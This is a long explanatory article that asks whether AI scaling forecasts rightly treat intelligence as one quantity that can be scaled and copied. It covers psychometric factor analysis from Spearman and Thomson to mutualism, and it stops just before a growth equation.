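# Is general intelligence one quantity that can be scaled and copied cheaply?

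## What it means to call intelligence one quantity that can be copied

Intelligence loosely means the ability of a person, animal or machine to learn, reason and solve problems. Experts have never settled on a definition. The online newsletter Notes from the Circus recounts that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy, no two of which fully agreed. Much writing about artificial intelligence nonetheless treats intelligence as one quantity that a system can have more or less of. On this view, more computing power increases that quantity, and anyone who owns a machine with a given amount can copy the machine at little cost. Forecasts of how soon machines will outdo people, and of how much work they could then take on, often start from this assumption.

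The machines in question are mostly language models, programs that take a stretch of text and produce a likely continuation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. A model's behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set by training. During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, compares its prediction with the real fragment, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. When training ends, the parameters form a file. Running that file to produce output is called inference, and every answer uses more computing power. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

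### Altman, Aschenbrenner and Kelly

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, stated the assumption concisely in *Three Observations*, a blog post of February 2025. He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", mainly training compute, data and inference compute. On this view, each additional unit of intelligence requires multiplying resources by the same factor. If going from 1 million to 10 million dollars adds one unit, the next unit takes 100 million and the one after that a billion. He added that the cost of using a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months". Then he asked readers to picture a software agent as a junior colleague: "Now imagine 1,000 of them. Or 1 million of them." In the same passage he described this colleague as "great at some things but surprisingly bad at others", which fits poorly with the idea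 that its intelligence is a single number.

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner likened OpenAI's language model GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, its successor GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a "smart high schooler". On the estimates he cites, GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-2. Better algorithms achieve the same performance with less computation, and he combines these gains with increases in computation into one measure, effective compute. He expected effective compute to grow another 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, producing another jump as large as the one from preschool to high school. He wrote that believing models might do an AI researcher's work by 2027 "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

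Aschenbrenner granted that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed" and that GPT-4 was "somewhat uneven". In his own examples, GPT-2 could write a half-coherent paragraph about the Civil War but could barely count to five, a combination no preschooler shows. He attributed most such gaps to "hobbling", meaning that the raw intelligence was mostly there and that tools or better training methods would release it. This is hard to test because any failure can be blamed on hobbling until someone removes the obstacle. If that requires new training on the task that failed, the appeal to raw intelligence explains nothing.

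*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, measures AI ability in standard deviations, based on how widely people in a profession vary around their average. One standard deviation above average is the 84th percentile, and two is the 98th. The post's guess, with "huge" error bars, is that once AI systems match top human experts, each tenfold increase in effective compute will add about 1.2 standard deviations of ability, along with three times as many copies and 1.25 times the speed. Part of the evidence is GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 on American admission tests, which was 1.4 standard deviations on the verbal GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT, 1.0 on the quantitative GRE and 0.5 on the SAT. These gains average about one, but a single figure per tenfold increase doesn't show that the same increase in resources produced almost three times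 as large a gain on the verbal GRE as on the SAT.

Statements of this kind need more than a ranking. Notes from the Circus, which criticises both Altman and Aschenbrenner, takes its objection from the psychologist Joel Michell, who argues that an attribute is a quantity only if amounts of it add up to other amounts, as lengths do, and that scientists have to establish this before they attach numbers. The Mohs scale gives only the order of minerals by hardness. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. An IQ score also ranks a person relative to other people and has no zero. If a scale gives only order, anyone can stretch or squeeze it without changing a ranking, so Altman's claim that intelligence grows with the log of resources means no more than that it grows with resources. The logarithm becomes meaningful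 once somebody fixes a unit, such as a standard deviation or the score on a particular benchmark, but the claim is then about that unit.

Eight years before Altman's post, Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, wrote in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that "Intelligence is not a single dimension, so 'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept." He argued that people who draw intelligence as a rising line treat it like loudness in decibels, but nobody can arrange a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla along such a line. A squirrel remembers for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human can do, but is dim in other respects. Kelly made the same point about physical ability. Machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, but after two centuries of industry no single machine beats an average human at everything he or she does.

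*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, found Kelly's essay unconvincing, and the essay has two clear gaps. First, even if intelligence has many dimensions, a machine could exceed people on every one of them, and "smarter than humans" would then have a clear meaning. Kelly did predict that no single machine will do this, but he based the prediction on his belief in engineering trade-offs, and it does not follow from the number of dimensions. Second, his animal examples don't settle whether people or language models can be ranked. The number of dimensions in a set of scores depends on who is in the set, so people, or language models, may fit fairly well on one scale even if octopuses and gorillas do not.

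### Five claims in one assumption

Altman and Kelly partly talk past each other. The assumption bundles together at least five claims, and different evidence bears on each:

- The summary claim: one number predicts performance across tasks.
- The cause claim: one underlying ability produces that pattern.
- The transfer claim: improving performance on one kind of task improves it on the others.
- The scaling claim: more resources raise all abilities together and predictably.
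- The copying claim: once a level of intelligence exists, people can reproduce it at small cost.

Altman's statement that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it is a scaling claim, and it assumes the summary claim. His example of a million AI coworkers depends on the copying claim. Aschenbrenner treats "raw intelligence" as a cause of a model's performance. Kelly mainly disputes the summary claim.

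Physical fitness is a useful comparison because people also discuss it as if it were one thing, yet nobody is tempted to think that the five claims must all be true or all be false of it. The summary claim comes first, and it needs some statistics.

### One dominant factor among ten tests

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 1, changes in one set are exactly proportional to changes in the other. At 0, the two sets have no linear relationship, and below 0, high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other. When all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another, psychologists call this a positive manifold.

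Suppose a large group of people takes ten tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.45. If each test is rescaled so that its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 1, the total variance is 10. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores with the largest variance. By convention, the squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights could increase the variance without limit. Since all the correlations are equal, the best weights are also equal, so each is 1/√10. The unweighted sum of the scores has a variance of 50.5, which is 1 for each of the ten tests plus 0.45 for each of the 90 ordered pairs of different tests. Applying the weights divides this by 10, so the first principal component accounts for 5.05 of the total variance of 10.

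That figure is the first eigenvalue of the table of correlations. An eigenvalue is the amount of variance along one of the independent directions in which the scores vary, and there are as many eigenvalues as tests. For K tests that all correlate at ρ, *A Geometric Perspective on the Power of Principal Component Association Tests* (2017) gives the general rule:

$$\lambda_1 = 1 + (K-1)\rho, \qquad \lambda_2 = \dots = \lambda_K = 1-\rho$$

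If every pair of ten tests correlates at 0.45, the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 1 + 9 × 0.45 = 5.05, and the other nine are 0.55 each. The first component therefore accounts for 50.5 per cent of the variance and each of the others for 5.5 per cent.

A general factor is the single statistical dimension that captures most of what a set of scores shares. In human psychology it is called g, and *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* describes it as a universal finding whose cause is still a mystery. Researchers often measure it with the first principal component, which only summarizes the scores, whereas factor analysis, the other common method, assumes that unobserved variables underlie them.

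A positive manifold and a large first component are largely the same finding, because the size of the component follows arithmetically from the correlations. Even if the 45 correlations differ from one another, as long as they average 0.45, the equally weighted sum has a variance of 5.05. The first component is the weighted sum with the largest variance, so its variance must be at least 5.05. *Generic Features in the Spectral Decomposition of Correlation Matrices* (2021) proves lower bounds of this sort from the average and spread of the correlations.

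Effective dimensionality takes the other nine eigenvalues into account as well. It is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

$$\frac{(5.05 + 9 \times 0.55)^2}{5.05^2 + 9 \times 0.55^2} = \frac{100}{28.2} \approx 3.5$$

The result is the number of uncorrelated dimensions of equal variance that would give the same overall pattern (Del Giudice, 2020, *Effective Dimensionality*). It is 1 when all ten tests correlate perfectly and 10 when none of them correlate. The formula is also called the participation ratio, for instance in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), which applies it to survey answers. Other formulas give different results. On the same ten tests, one based on Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the variance spreads over the components, gives 5.9, and one that uses only the largest eigenvalue gives 2.0. Del Giudice considers the participation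 ratio a conservative choice and the largest-eigenvalue formula too insensitive for most purposes.

So one factor can account for half the variance while the tests still have an effective dimensionality of 3.5. Random error in the scores weakens the correlations and raises this figure, so it is not a count of abilities. Suppose each test would correlate at 0.9 with a repeat of itself. Error then makes up a tenth of the variance, and correcting for it raises the correlations from 0.45 to 0.5 and lowers the effective dimensionality from 3.5 to 3.1. In each test, the general factor accounts for 45 per cent of the variance and error for 10 per cent. The other 45 per cent is stable and specific to that test.

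A quite different structure can also produce the same headline number. If the ten tests form two families of five, with correlations of 0.6 within each family and 0.33 between them, the average correlation is still 0.45 and the first component still accounts for 50.5 per cent of the variance. But there is now a second component, with an eigenvalue of 1.75, that separates people who do better on one family from those who do better on the other. Effective dimensionality falls slightly, to 3.35, although most people would say this battery measures two abilities.

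Endurance sports come close to the second case. *Endurance tests capture complementary dimensions of physical performance* examined six common tests and found a general endurance factor that explained 59.4 per cent of the variance among men and 70.5 per cent among women. Further components distinguished rowing from running. Among the men, running tests correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.74 and the two rowing tests at 0.82, but running correlated with rowing at only 0.33 to 0.47. A coach who picked a rowing crew using only the general score would do much better than chance but would miss some good rowers.

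The summary claim should be tested by prediction. A number computed from some tasks should forecast scores on other tasks, for people or models that played no part in building it. Frequent changes of rank from task to task would be evidence against the claim. The choice of tests also matters. *Examination of Construct Validity and Criterion-Related Validity of the German Motor Test* found a correlation of −0.67 between sprint time and long jump among Egyptian schoolchildren (fast sprinters jump far), but only 0.08 between a six-minute run and flexibility. In *Evaluation of Latent Models Assessing Physical Fitness and the Healthy Eating Index*, flexibility again did not fit with the other measures, and after the researchers dropped it, a single factor fitted the rest. Dropping it may be reasonable if the aim is to measure stamina and strength. But such choices can produce a positive manifold,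 and people who assemble benchmarks for language models make similar choices.

### Why none of the claims entails the next

One number can summarize many measurements well even if they have no single cause. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* contrasts thermometers with economic indexes. Readings from mediocre thermometers in many places yield one factor, temperature, which is a physical property that drives them all. An economic index also condenses many figures into one, but it does not make any company prosper. Physical fitness looks more like the index. *Genetic Regulation of Physical Fitness in Children* gave 15 fitness tests to 198 pairs of Portuguese twins and estimated how far the same genetic differences affected each pair of tests. Of the 105 genetic correlations, 65 per cent fell between 0.2 and 0.6, meaning that those pairs of tests shared 4 to 36 per cent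 of their genetic variation. The sample is small, but the causes overlap only in part, and a single source common to all the tests looks unlikely.

To support the claim that a single property causes test scores to correlate, researchers would have to identify that property, measure it independently of the scores, and show that changing it changes all of them. A working theory in which many separate causes produce the same correlations would weaken the claim. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) discusses whether latent variables, which researchers infer from scores rather than observe directly, must act within individuals to count as causes. Borsboom and two colleagues had argued in 2003 that differences in a latent variable may cause differences in scores between people even if the variable causes nothing within any one person. Weinberger replied that anything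 worth calling a cause must act within the individual. Similarly, if large models beat small ones at everything, that would show how models differ but not whether any one of them contains a general ability.

Even if performance on different tasks has a common cause, training on one task may not improve performance on the others, because practice can improve one skill without changing the shared cause. A rower who learns a better stroke does not become a faster runner, even if heart and lungs explain most of the differences between athletes in both sports. Researchers can test for transfer by training people, or a model, on one kind of task, testing them on kinds they did not practise, and comparing the results with those of a group that had no such training. Gains on the unpractised tasks support the claim that training transfers, and gains confined to the practised task count against it.

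Even if training transfers, so that cycling makes people better runners, nobody yet knows how much each extra hour of cycling helps. The benefit may shrink with more training, differ between running and jumping, or become a harm if the cyclist is injured. For the scaling claim to hold, abilities must improve together and at a predictable rate. Good evidence for it would be an accurate forecast of a larger model's scores on many tasks, made before the model is trained. Abilities that stall or decline while the average rises would be evidence against it.

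The scaling claim can also hold without transfer between abilities. A decathlete who doubles the practice time in all ten events may improve in all ten, even if practising one event doesn't help with any other. Similarly, a larger training run often includes more text about every subject, so improvement in every subject as training compute grows is weak evidence for transfer, and even weaker evidence for a single cause.

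The claim about copying concerns what happens after intelligence has been increased. Exercise improves most people's fitness fairly reliably, but nobody can copy a fit body, so each new person has to do the training again. A pocket calculator's program costs almost nothing to copy, yet it has no general intelligence. Cheap copying is therefore possible even if the other four claims are false, and it is not evidence for them.

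A language model's parameter file is easy to duplicate, but Altman's thousand or million colleagues also need computers to run on, and every answer adds to the cost. Redwood Research therefore counts copies, speed and quality of thought as separate things that effective compute can provide. The copying claim gains support if creating and running another instance to do the same work costs a small fraction of what it cost to create the first. It loses support if running costs approach human wages, or if cheap reproductions match the original on familiar tasks but do worse on others. An exact copy has the same weaknesses as the original, so copying an agent that is bad at a task does not produce one that is good at it.

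## The general factor in human test scores

The oldest evidence for the summary claim comes from English schoolchildren. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the psychologist Charles Spearman asked whether children who did well in one kind of mental work also did well in others, and whether they had sharper senses. His two most useful samples were the 24 oldest children at a village school in Berkshire and 33 boys at a preparatory school that mainly trained pupils for Harrow.

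### What Spearman measured

Spearman tested the village children one at a time, on a different day for each sense, by having them compare pairs of tones, weights and grey cards. He narrowed the difference within each pair until a child could pick the higher, heavier or darker one only eight times in ten. Three people separately graded the children's intelligence, either for cleverness at school or for common sense outside it. Comparing the three senses with the three gradings gave nine positive correlations, which averaged 0.38 and were all at least 0.25.

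At the preparatory school Spearman had examination results in four subjects. "English" covered every lesson taught in English, such as history and geography. Older boys naturally came higher in the school, so he compared each boy's rank in the examinations with his rank by age. A boy who came 20th and was 22nd by age had done two places better than expected, and Spearman put him above a boy who came 15th and was 16th by age. He added a pitch test and a ranking of musical ability, for which he used only the 22 boys who took music lessons. The correlations were:

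| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Classics correlates most strongly with the other measures, followed by French. Even musical ability correlates more strongly with each school subject than with the ability to tell two tones apart.

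Spearman did not stop at these raw figures. Errors of measurement lower a correlation, and he had worked out a correction. He took the average correlation between two groups of measures and divided it by the square root of the product of the average correlations within each group. The result estimates how closely the common element of one group matches the common element of the other. In the village, the intelligence gradings correlated with one another at 0.55 and the senses at 0.25, so the estimate is

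$$\frac{0.38}{\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.25}} \approx 1.02$$

A correlation cannot exceed 1, and after further checks Spearman settled on 1.00. He concluded that the intelligence gradings and the senses had the same element in common. To test the formula, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, but the corrected figure again came to about 1, as it should have. The formula works when the inputs are good, but it cannot make up for having only 24 children. If the senses had correlated at 0.35 instead of 0.25, a difference that chance could easily produce in so small a sample, the corrected figure would have been 0.87. If they had correlated at 0.15, it would have been an impossible 1.32.

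### Dividing a score into two parts

Psychologists know Spearman's explanation as the two-factor theory. Each score has a part that comes from a general factor, present in all the tests, and a part specific to that test:

$$z_{ij} = a_j g_i + s_{ij}$$

Here z is person i's score on test j, in standard deviations from the average, and g is that person's standing on the general factor. The test's loading, a, is its correlation with the general factor, and s is the part of the score specific to the test, including error. If a test has a loading of 0.8, the general factor accounts for 64 per cent of the variance in its scores (0.8 squared), and s accounts for the other 36 per cent.

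If the specific parts have nothing to do with one another, two tests can correlate only through the general factor, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Four tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 should therefore have correlations of 0.72 between the first and second, 0.42 between the third and fourth, and so on. Spearman later turned this into a test of the theory. Split the four tests into two pairs and multiply the correlations of the pairs. There are three ways to do this, and all three products should be equal, because each is the product of the same four loadings:

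$$r_{12}r_{34} = r_{13}r_{24} = r_{14}r_{23}$$

In the example, 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56 all equal 0.302. The difference between any two of these products is called a tetrad difference, and it must be zero if a single general factor explains all the correlations. If the third and fourth tests also both depended on vocabulary, they might correlate at 0.60 instead of 0.42. The first product would then rise to 0.432 while the others stayed at 0.302, so one general factor could not explain all the correlations. An influence shared by only some of the tests, such as vocabulary here, is called a group factor.

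The four school subjects at the preparatory school give products of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. With at most 33 boys, each correlation has a standard error of around 0.1, so these figures are consistent with a single factor but also with many other structures.

Spearman had already encountered a group factor. He compared Latin translation and Latin grammar with French prose and French dictation, and the common element of the Latin pair correlated with that of the French pair at 0.86 rather than 1. About a quarter of the variance in each pair's common element was therefore specific to that pair. He thought group factors arose only among very similar activities. Cyril Burt and other psychologists then found many violations of the tetrad rule in larger data sets, and Spearman reluctantly came to accept group factors.

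### Thurstone's primary abilities and the hierarchy

In *Primary Mental Abilities* (1938), the American psychologist Louis Thurstone analysed 56 tests and reported seven main abilities instead of one general factor: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, space, memory, perceptual speed and inductive reasoning. At first he looked for abilities that were independent of one another. But people who did well on one of the seven tended to do well on the others, and Thurstone later let his factors correlate. Applying factor analysis to the correlated factors themselves then yields a general factor at a higher level.

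In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data and arranged the results in three layers. Many narrow abilities, such as spelling and memory span, are at the bottom. About eight broad abilities are in the middle, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallized ability (acquired knowledge and language), and a single general factor is at the top. Psychologists later combined this scheme with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn, who had distinguished fluid from crystallized ability, to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. Horn never accepted the general factor. A century after Spearman's paper, *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reported wide consensus on a hierarchy with general intelligence at its top, but added that specific abilities improve long-term forecasts of how people's lives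 turn out.

### Gould's objection and the reply to it

The data do not determine which axes a factor analysis should use. In the earlier battery of two families of five tests, scores correlated at 0.6 within each family and 0.33 between them. The first principal component correlates at 0.71 with all ten tests. The second correlates at 0.42 with one family and −0.42 with the other, and together the two components account for 68 per cent of the variance. A researcher may turn both axes by 45 degrees, which is called rotation. One axis then correlates at 0.80 with the first family and 0.21 with the second, and the other axis does the reverse. Each accounts for 34 per cent of the variance, so the total is still 68 per cent. Rotation leaves the test scores unchanged but replaces the general dimension with two separate abilities.

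In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould based his case against the general factor on the fact that Spearman's axes and Thurstone's fit the same data equally well. He argued that we therefore cannot infer from the axes that there is a single thing in the head. He called this inference reification, the mistake of treating an abstraction as an object.

However, rotation moves the axes without changing the correlations between tests. Afterwards, every test still correlates at 0.21 with the other family's axis. If the researcher models the two families as two abilities that are free to correlate, those abilities correlate at 0.33/0.6, or 0.55, a correlation that still has to be explained. A general factor on which both abilities depend equally would account for 33 per cent of the variance in each test, the family ability for another 27, and the test's own specific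 part and error for the remaining 40. The first component accounted for 50.5 per cent, so it can exaggerate the general factor's share considerably when tests come in families.

Gould was right that no rotation can show that a general factor is a real cause. But rotation does not remove the positive correlations between test scores, and the summary claim depends only on those. The correlations do not show that one ability produces them, because models without such an ability, including Godfrey Thomson's sampling model and the theory of mutualism, also produce positive correlations.

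### Agreement between test batteries

The average correlation between tests in a broad battery is typically about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance. Horn objected that the factor is arbitrary if it changes with the choice of tests.

Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, tested whether different test batteries measure the same general factor. During a week of assessments, 436 adults took three batteries, 42 tests in all. Most of the adults were twins who had grown up apart, or the twins' spouses and relatives. Different groups of psychologists had built the batteries, and no two tests were the same. One battery emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, and another emphasised patterns and non-verbal reasoning. The third, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, was fairly balanced and mostly asked for free answers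 instead of multiple choice. The researchers modelled the broad abilities and the general factor separately for each battery, then estimated the correlations between the three general factors as 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

This strong result describes estimated factors with measurement error removed, so a person's actual scores on two batteries would agree less closely. The high agreement is also partly mathematical. By a theorem that Johnson and colleagues cite against earlier studies, two weighted sums of many positively correlated scores will correlate almost perfectly whatever the positive weights. Their own comparison is more demanding because the batteries share no tests. The general factors could have differed if tests had correlated much more strongly within a battery than across batteries, but that did not happen. So the summary does not depend much on who picked the tests, at least among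 those that psychologists regard as mental ability tests. The same result would follow from any theory on which such tests all correlate, so it is weak evidence for the cause claim.

Although different test batteries agree on the general factor, Johnson and colleagues suggest that it covers perhaps half of the variability in mental ability. Its loadings ranged from 0.31 for tracing a path through a grid of dots to 0.85 for a test on family relationships, with vocabulary tests above 0.8. The average of the 42 squared loadings implies that the factor explains 38 per cent of the variance in test scores. Much of the rest reflected other abilities that also appeared across batteries, including numerical facility, memory span and processing speed.

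Genetic data also show a general factor. De la Fuente and colleagues (2021), in *A General Dimension of Genetic Sharing across Diverse Cognitive Traits*, used seven cognitive tests and genome-wide data on between about 11,000 and 332,000 people, depending on the test. A general genetic factor accounted for an average of 58 per cent of the genetic variance in the tests, ranging from 9 to 95 per cent across tests. Many of the same genetic differences therefore affect scores on many tests. They might still act through hundreds of separate routes in the brain, so the genetic factor is also a statistical summary.

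### Predicting results at school and at work

The strongest evidence that the general factor predicts outcomes comes from school results. *Intelligence and Educational Achievement* (Deary et al., 2007) reports a correlation of 0.81 between general ability at 11 and a general factor of exam results at 16, in a study of more than 70,000 English children. *Intelligence and School Grades* (Roth et al., 2015) combines 240 samples and reports a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and grades, after corrections. Much of the gap is probably because teachers' grades are a noisier and narrower measure than a factor drawn from many national exams.

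For work, the standard figure was long 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. This is a validity, meaning a correlation between scores on a selection test and job performance. Paul Sackett's group cut it to 0.31 in 2022, and Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain why. The dispute is about range restriction. Employers tend not to hire the weakest applicants, so scores vary less among employees than among applicants, and this lowers the correlation. Researchers correct for it with a formula whose simplest version is

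$$r_c = \frac{r/u}{\sqrt{1 + r^2\,(1/u^2 - 1)}}$$

where r is the correlation among employees and u is the spread of their scores divided by the spread among applicants. Hunter put u at 0.67. That would turn a correlation of 0.31 into 0.44.

Estimates of u usually came from predictive studies, which test applicants and measure their performance later. But about 80 per cent of the studies in this literature are concurrent, which means they test people who already have the job. Employers had seldom used the test in question to hire those people, so Sackett and colleagues argue that range restriction was usually slight and that the large correction had inflated the estimates. Their figure of 0.31 corrects only for unreliable measures of performance.

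*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) found a still lower correlation with job performance, 0.16 raw and 0.22 corrected, after combining 153 samples from this century with a total of 40,740 people. Sackett and colleagues suggest that the older data came largely from manufacturing and that jobs now involve more teamwork, which ability tests predict less well. Leaving ability out of a set of six selection methods reduces the combined validity from 0.61 to 0.56 on their revised estimates, compared with a drop from 0.66 to 0.46 on the old ones.

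*A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* (Ones and Viswesvaran, 2023) rejects the revision. Most of the studies behind the figure of 0.31 used one American test battery whose manual gives the spread of scores in every sample, and Ones and Viswesvaran say that Hunter took his correction from those numbers. They think Sackett's group assumed that restriction was small without checking. They accept that scores vary about 10 per cent less among applicants for a job than in the working population, which Hunter used for comparison, and with that adjustment the formula above gives 0.40. They also ask, without giving evidence, whether studies since 2000 over-represent findings unfavourable to ability tests. The argument continues. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which Ones and Viswesvaran co-wrote, defends the continued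 use of the tests in hiring and admissions.

Ones and Viswesvaran seem to have the stronger argument about the old data, because recorded spreads should count for more than a general expectation about concurrent studies. But their argument doesn't support 0.51 as a figure for today's jobs, since the raw correlation of 0.16 in this century's studies would need a very large correction to reach it. A correlation of 0.51 accounts for 26 per cent of the variance in job performance, while 0.22 accounts for 5 per cent, so the uncertainty matters a good deal to anyone inferring economic output from test scores. Both sides agree that the correlation is positive, and Sackett and colleagues still consider ability the best available predictor where training is long and expensive, although nobody has yet rechecked the training figures for the same problem with range restriction.

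### High ability, other species and absolute levels

The general factor is also weaker among people who score high. Spearman noticed this himself, and psychologists call it Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Detterman and Daniel (1989), in *Correlations of Mental Tests with Each Other*, reported correlations up to about twice as high in low-scoring groups as in high-scoring ones. For ten equally correlated tests, a fall in the correlation from 0.5 to 0.25 would cut the first component from 55 per cent of the variance to 32.5. A single score would then be a much poorer guide to what a very able person is good at. Part of the effect may come from the tests, since an easy test cannot separate people near the top. Selecting a narrow band of scorers also lowers correlations, as Spearman pointed out in 1904 about a study of Columbia University students, so a fair comparison needs groups with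 a similar spread of scores.

Evidence from other species is mixed. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The Evolution of General Intelligence*, judged studies of rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence but warned that a statistical factor needs further validation before it is interpreted as general intelligence. Poirier and colleagues (2020), in *How General Is Cognitive Ability in Non-human Animals?*, pooled 555 correlations between cognitive measures and found an average of only 0.185. If ten tests all correlated at that level, the first component would account for 27 per cent of the variance, against 10 per cent if they were unrelated. Animal tests are often short and unreliable, which lowers the correlations, and a mouse may fail a maze because it is frightened. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues (2024) reported possible evidence of a general factor even in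 honeybees. If that finding holds up, it is a reason to be careful with the word "general", because correlations between bees' test scores don't show how wide a range of tasks bees can learn.

A general factor describes how members of a group differ from one another, not how much intelligence any of them has. Adding ten points to everyone's score on every test would leave all the correlations unchanged. If all humans had exactly equal abilities, their scores would differ only because of measurement error and the general factor would disappear, though they could all still reason, speak and do arithmetic.

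## Explanations of the human general factor and the training studies that test them

According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021), the most common interpretation of the general factor is that a general ability causes the pattern of test scores. But the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed with dice that the same pattern can arise without any general ability.

### Thomson's dice and the sampling model

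Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used a throw of several dice to represent a child's score on a test. If some of the dice also count towards a second test, the two scores correlate. The expected correlation is the number of shared dice divided by the square root of the product of the numbers of dice in the two tests. Two of his tests used 20 and 21 dice and shared 5, so their expected correlation was 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24.

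Thomson built ten tests from 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards one test only and 36 counted towards between two and five. Because no die counted towards all ten tests, there was no general factor. Thomson and his students threw the whole set 36 times, to imitate a class of 36 boys, and treated the totals as marks. They then applied the check that Spearman was using at the time, in which a value of 1 indicated a general factor, and got 1.04. Thomson estimated that an experimenter would need more than a thousand boys even to begin to tell the dice correlations from those produced by a real general factor.

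Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the overlaps in advance. Thomson agreed that they were not random, but said this was irrelevant because Spearman's calculations could not detect the arrangement. He also warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction, since the mathematics did not settle whether it exists.

In later work he dropped the special arrangement. Suppose the mind contains N independent elements, which Thomson called bonds, and people differ on each of them with a variance of 1. Test A uses each element with probability p and test B uses each with probability q. A score is the sum of the elements used. Test A then draws on about pN elements and test B on about qN, and about pqN serve both. Only the shared elements make the scores vary together, so the covariance is pqN, while the variances are pN and qN. The expected correlation is

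$$r_{AB} = \frac{pqN}{\sqrt{pN}\,\sqrt{qN}} = \sqrt{pq}$$

If test A uses 640 of 1,000 elements and test B uses 360, about 230 will serve both by chance, and the correlation between the tests will be 230 divided by √(640 × 360), or 0.48. Spearman's theory gives the same correlation for two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, because √p, where p is the proportion of elements a test uses, is mathematically equivalent to a loading. Four tests that use 81, 64, 49 and 36 per cent of the elements therefore have the same correlations as tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and every tetrad difference is zero.

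The battery of ten tests that all correlate at 0.45 can arise in the same way. If each test draws at random on 45 per cent of 10,000 elements, the first principal component will account for about half the variance, yet all ten tests will share only three or four elements on average.

In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi ran a simulation of this kind with 2,766 independent abilities, 11 tests and 1,000 imaginary people. A single factor described 47.8 per cent of the variance, and a standard statistical test did not reject the one-factor model. Across a thousand repeats, the average was 29 per cent. Shalizi points out that the simulated scores, if anything, fit a single factor too well, because real test batteries fail that test. The simplest sampling model therefore has the same defect as Spearman's original theory and needs a similar repair, with elements that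 cluster by subject matter. David Bartholomew and colleagues have since extended Thomson's model to several factors. In *Measuring mental capacity*, they call the sampling model and the general-ability model "statistically indistinguishable", although the two imply very different accounts of the brain.

Critics have therefore looked for evidence other than how well each explanation fits the correlations. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck made three objections to sampling. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings, although a narrow test should use few elements. Second, some tests that look unrelated correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage can destroy one ability and spare the rest, although damage to widely shared elements should impair abilities generally. *Network Models for Cognitive Development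 and Intelligence* questions how well established the facts behind these objections are. The first objection also assumes that a test that looks simple makes few demands on the mind, and nobody has a way to count the elements.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sides with Spearman for a different reason. He argues that an element that can help with any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson only divided Spearman's factor into parts. Chance alone doesn't produce the pattern either, because the shares p and q are properties of the tests that Thomson had to assume, just as Spearman assumed loadings. Tredoux adds that Thomson's model doesn't explain how a mind would select thousands of elements for a problem and combine their partial solutions.

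He is right about the algebra and the missing mechanism. But the causal claim requires a single underlying ability, which 10,000 independent elements don't amount to. Two people with the same total could have largely different strengths, and improving one element would barely change any score.

### Mutualism: abilities that help one another grow

Sampling explains the correlations between tests by what the tests share, whereas *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) explains them by how abilities develop. In its analogy, a survey of small lakes finds that every measure of water quality and wildlife correlates positively with every other. An ecologist could explain this without a general lake factor, because clean water helps plants, which in turn help fish. Children's abilities may likewise strengthen one another. A better short-term memory helps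 a child develop strategies, and good strategies make memory more efficient. A larger vocabulary helps with reasoning, and reasoning helps a child work out what new words mean.

The model borrows its growth equation from population biology:

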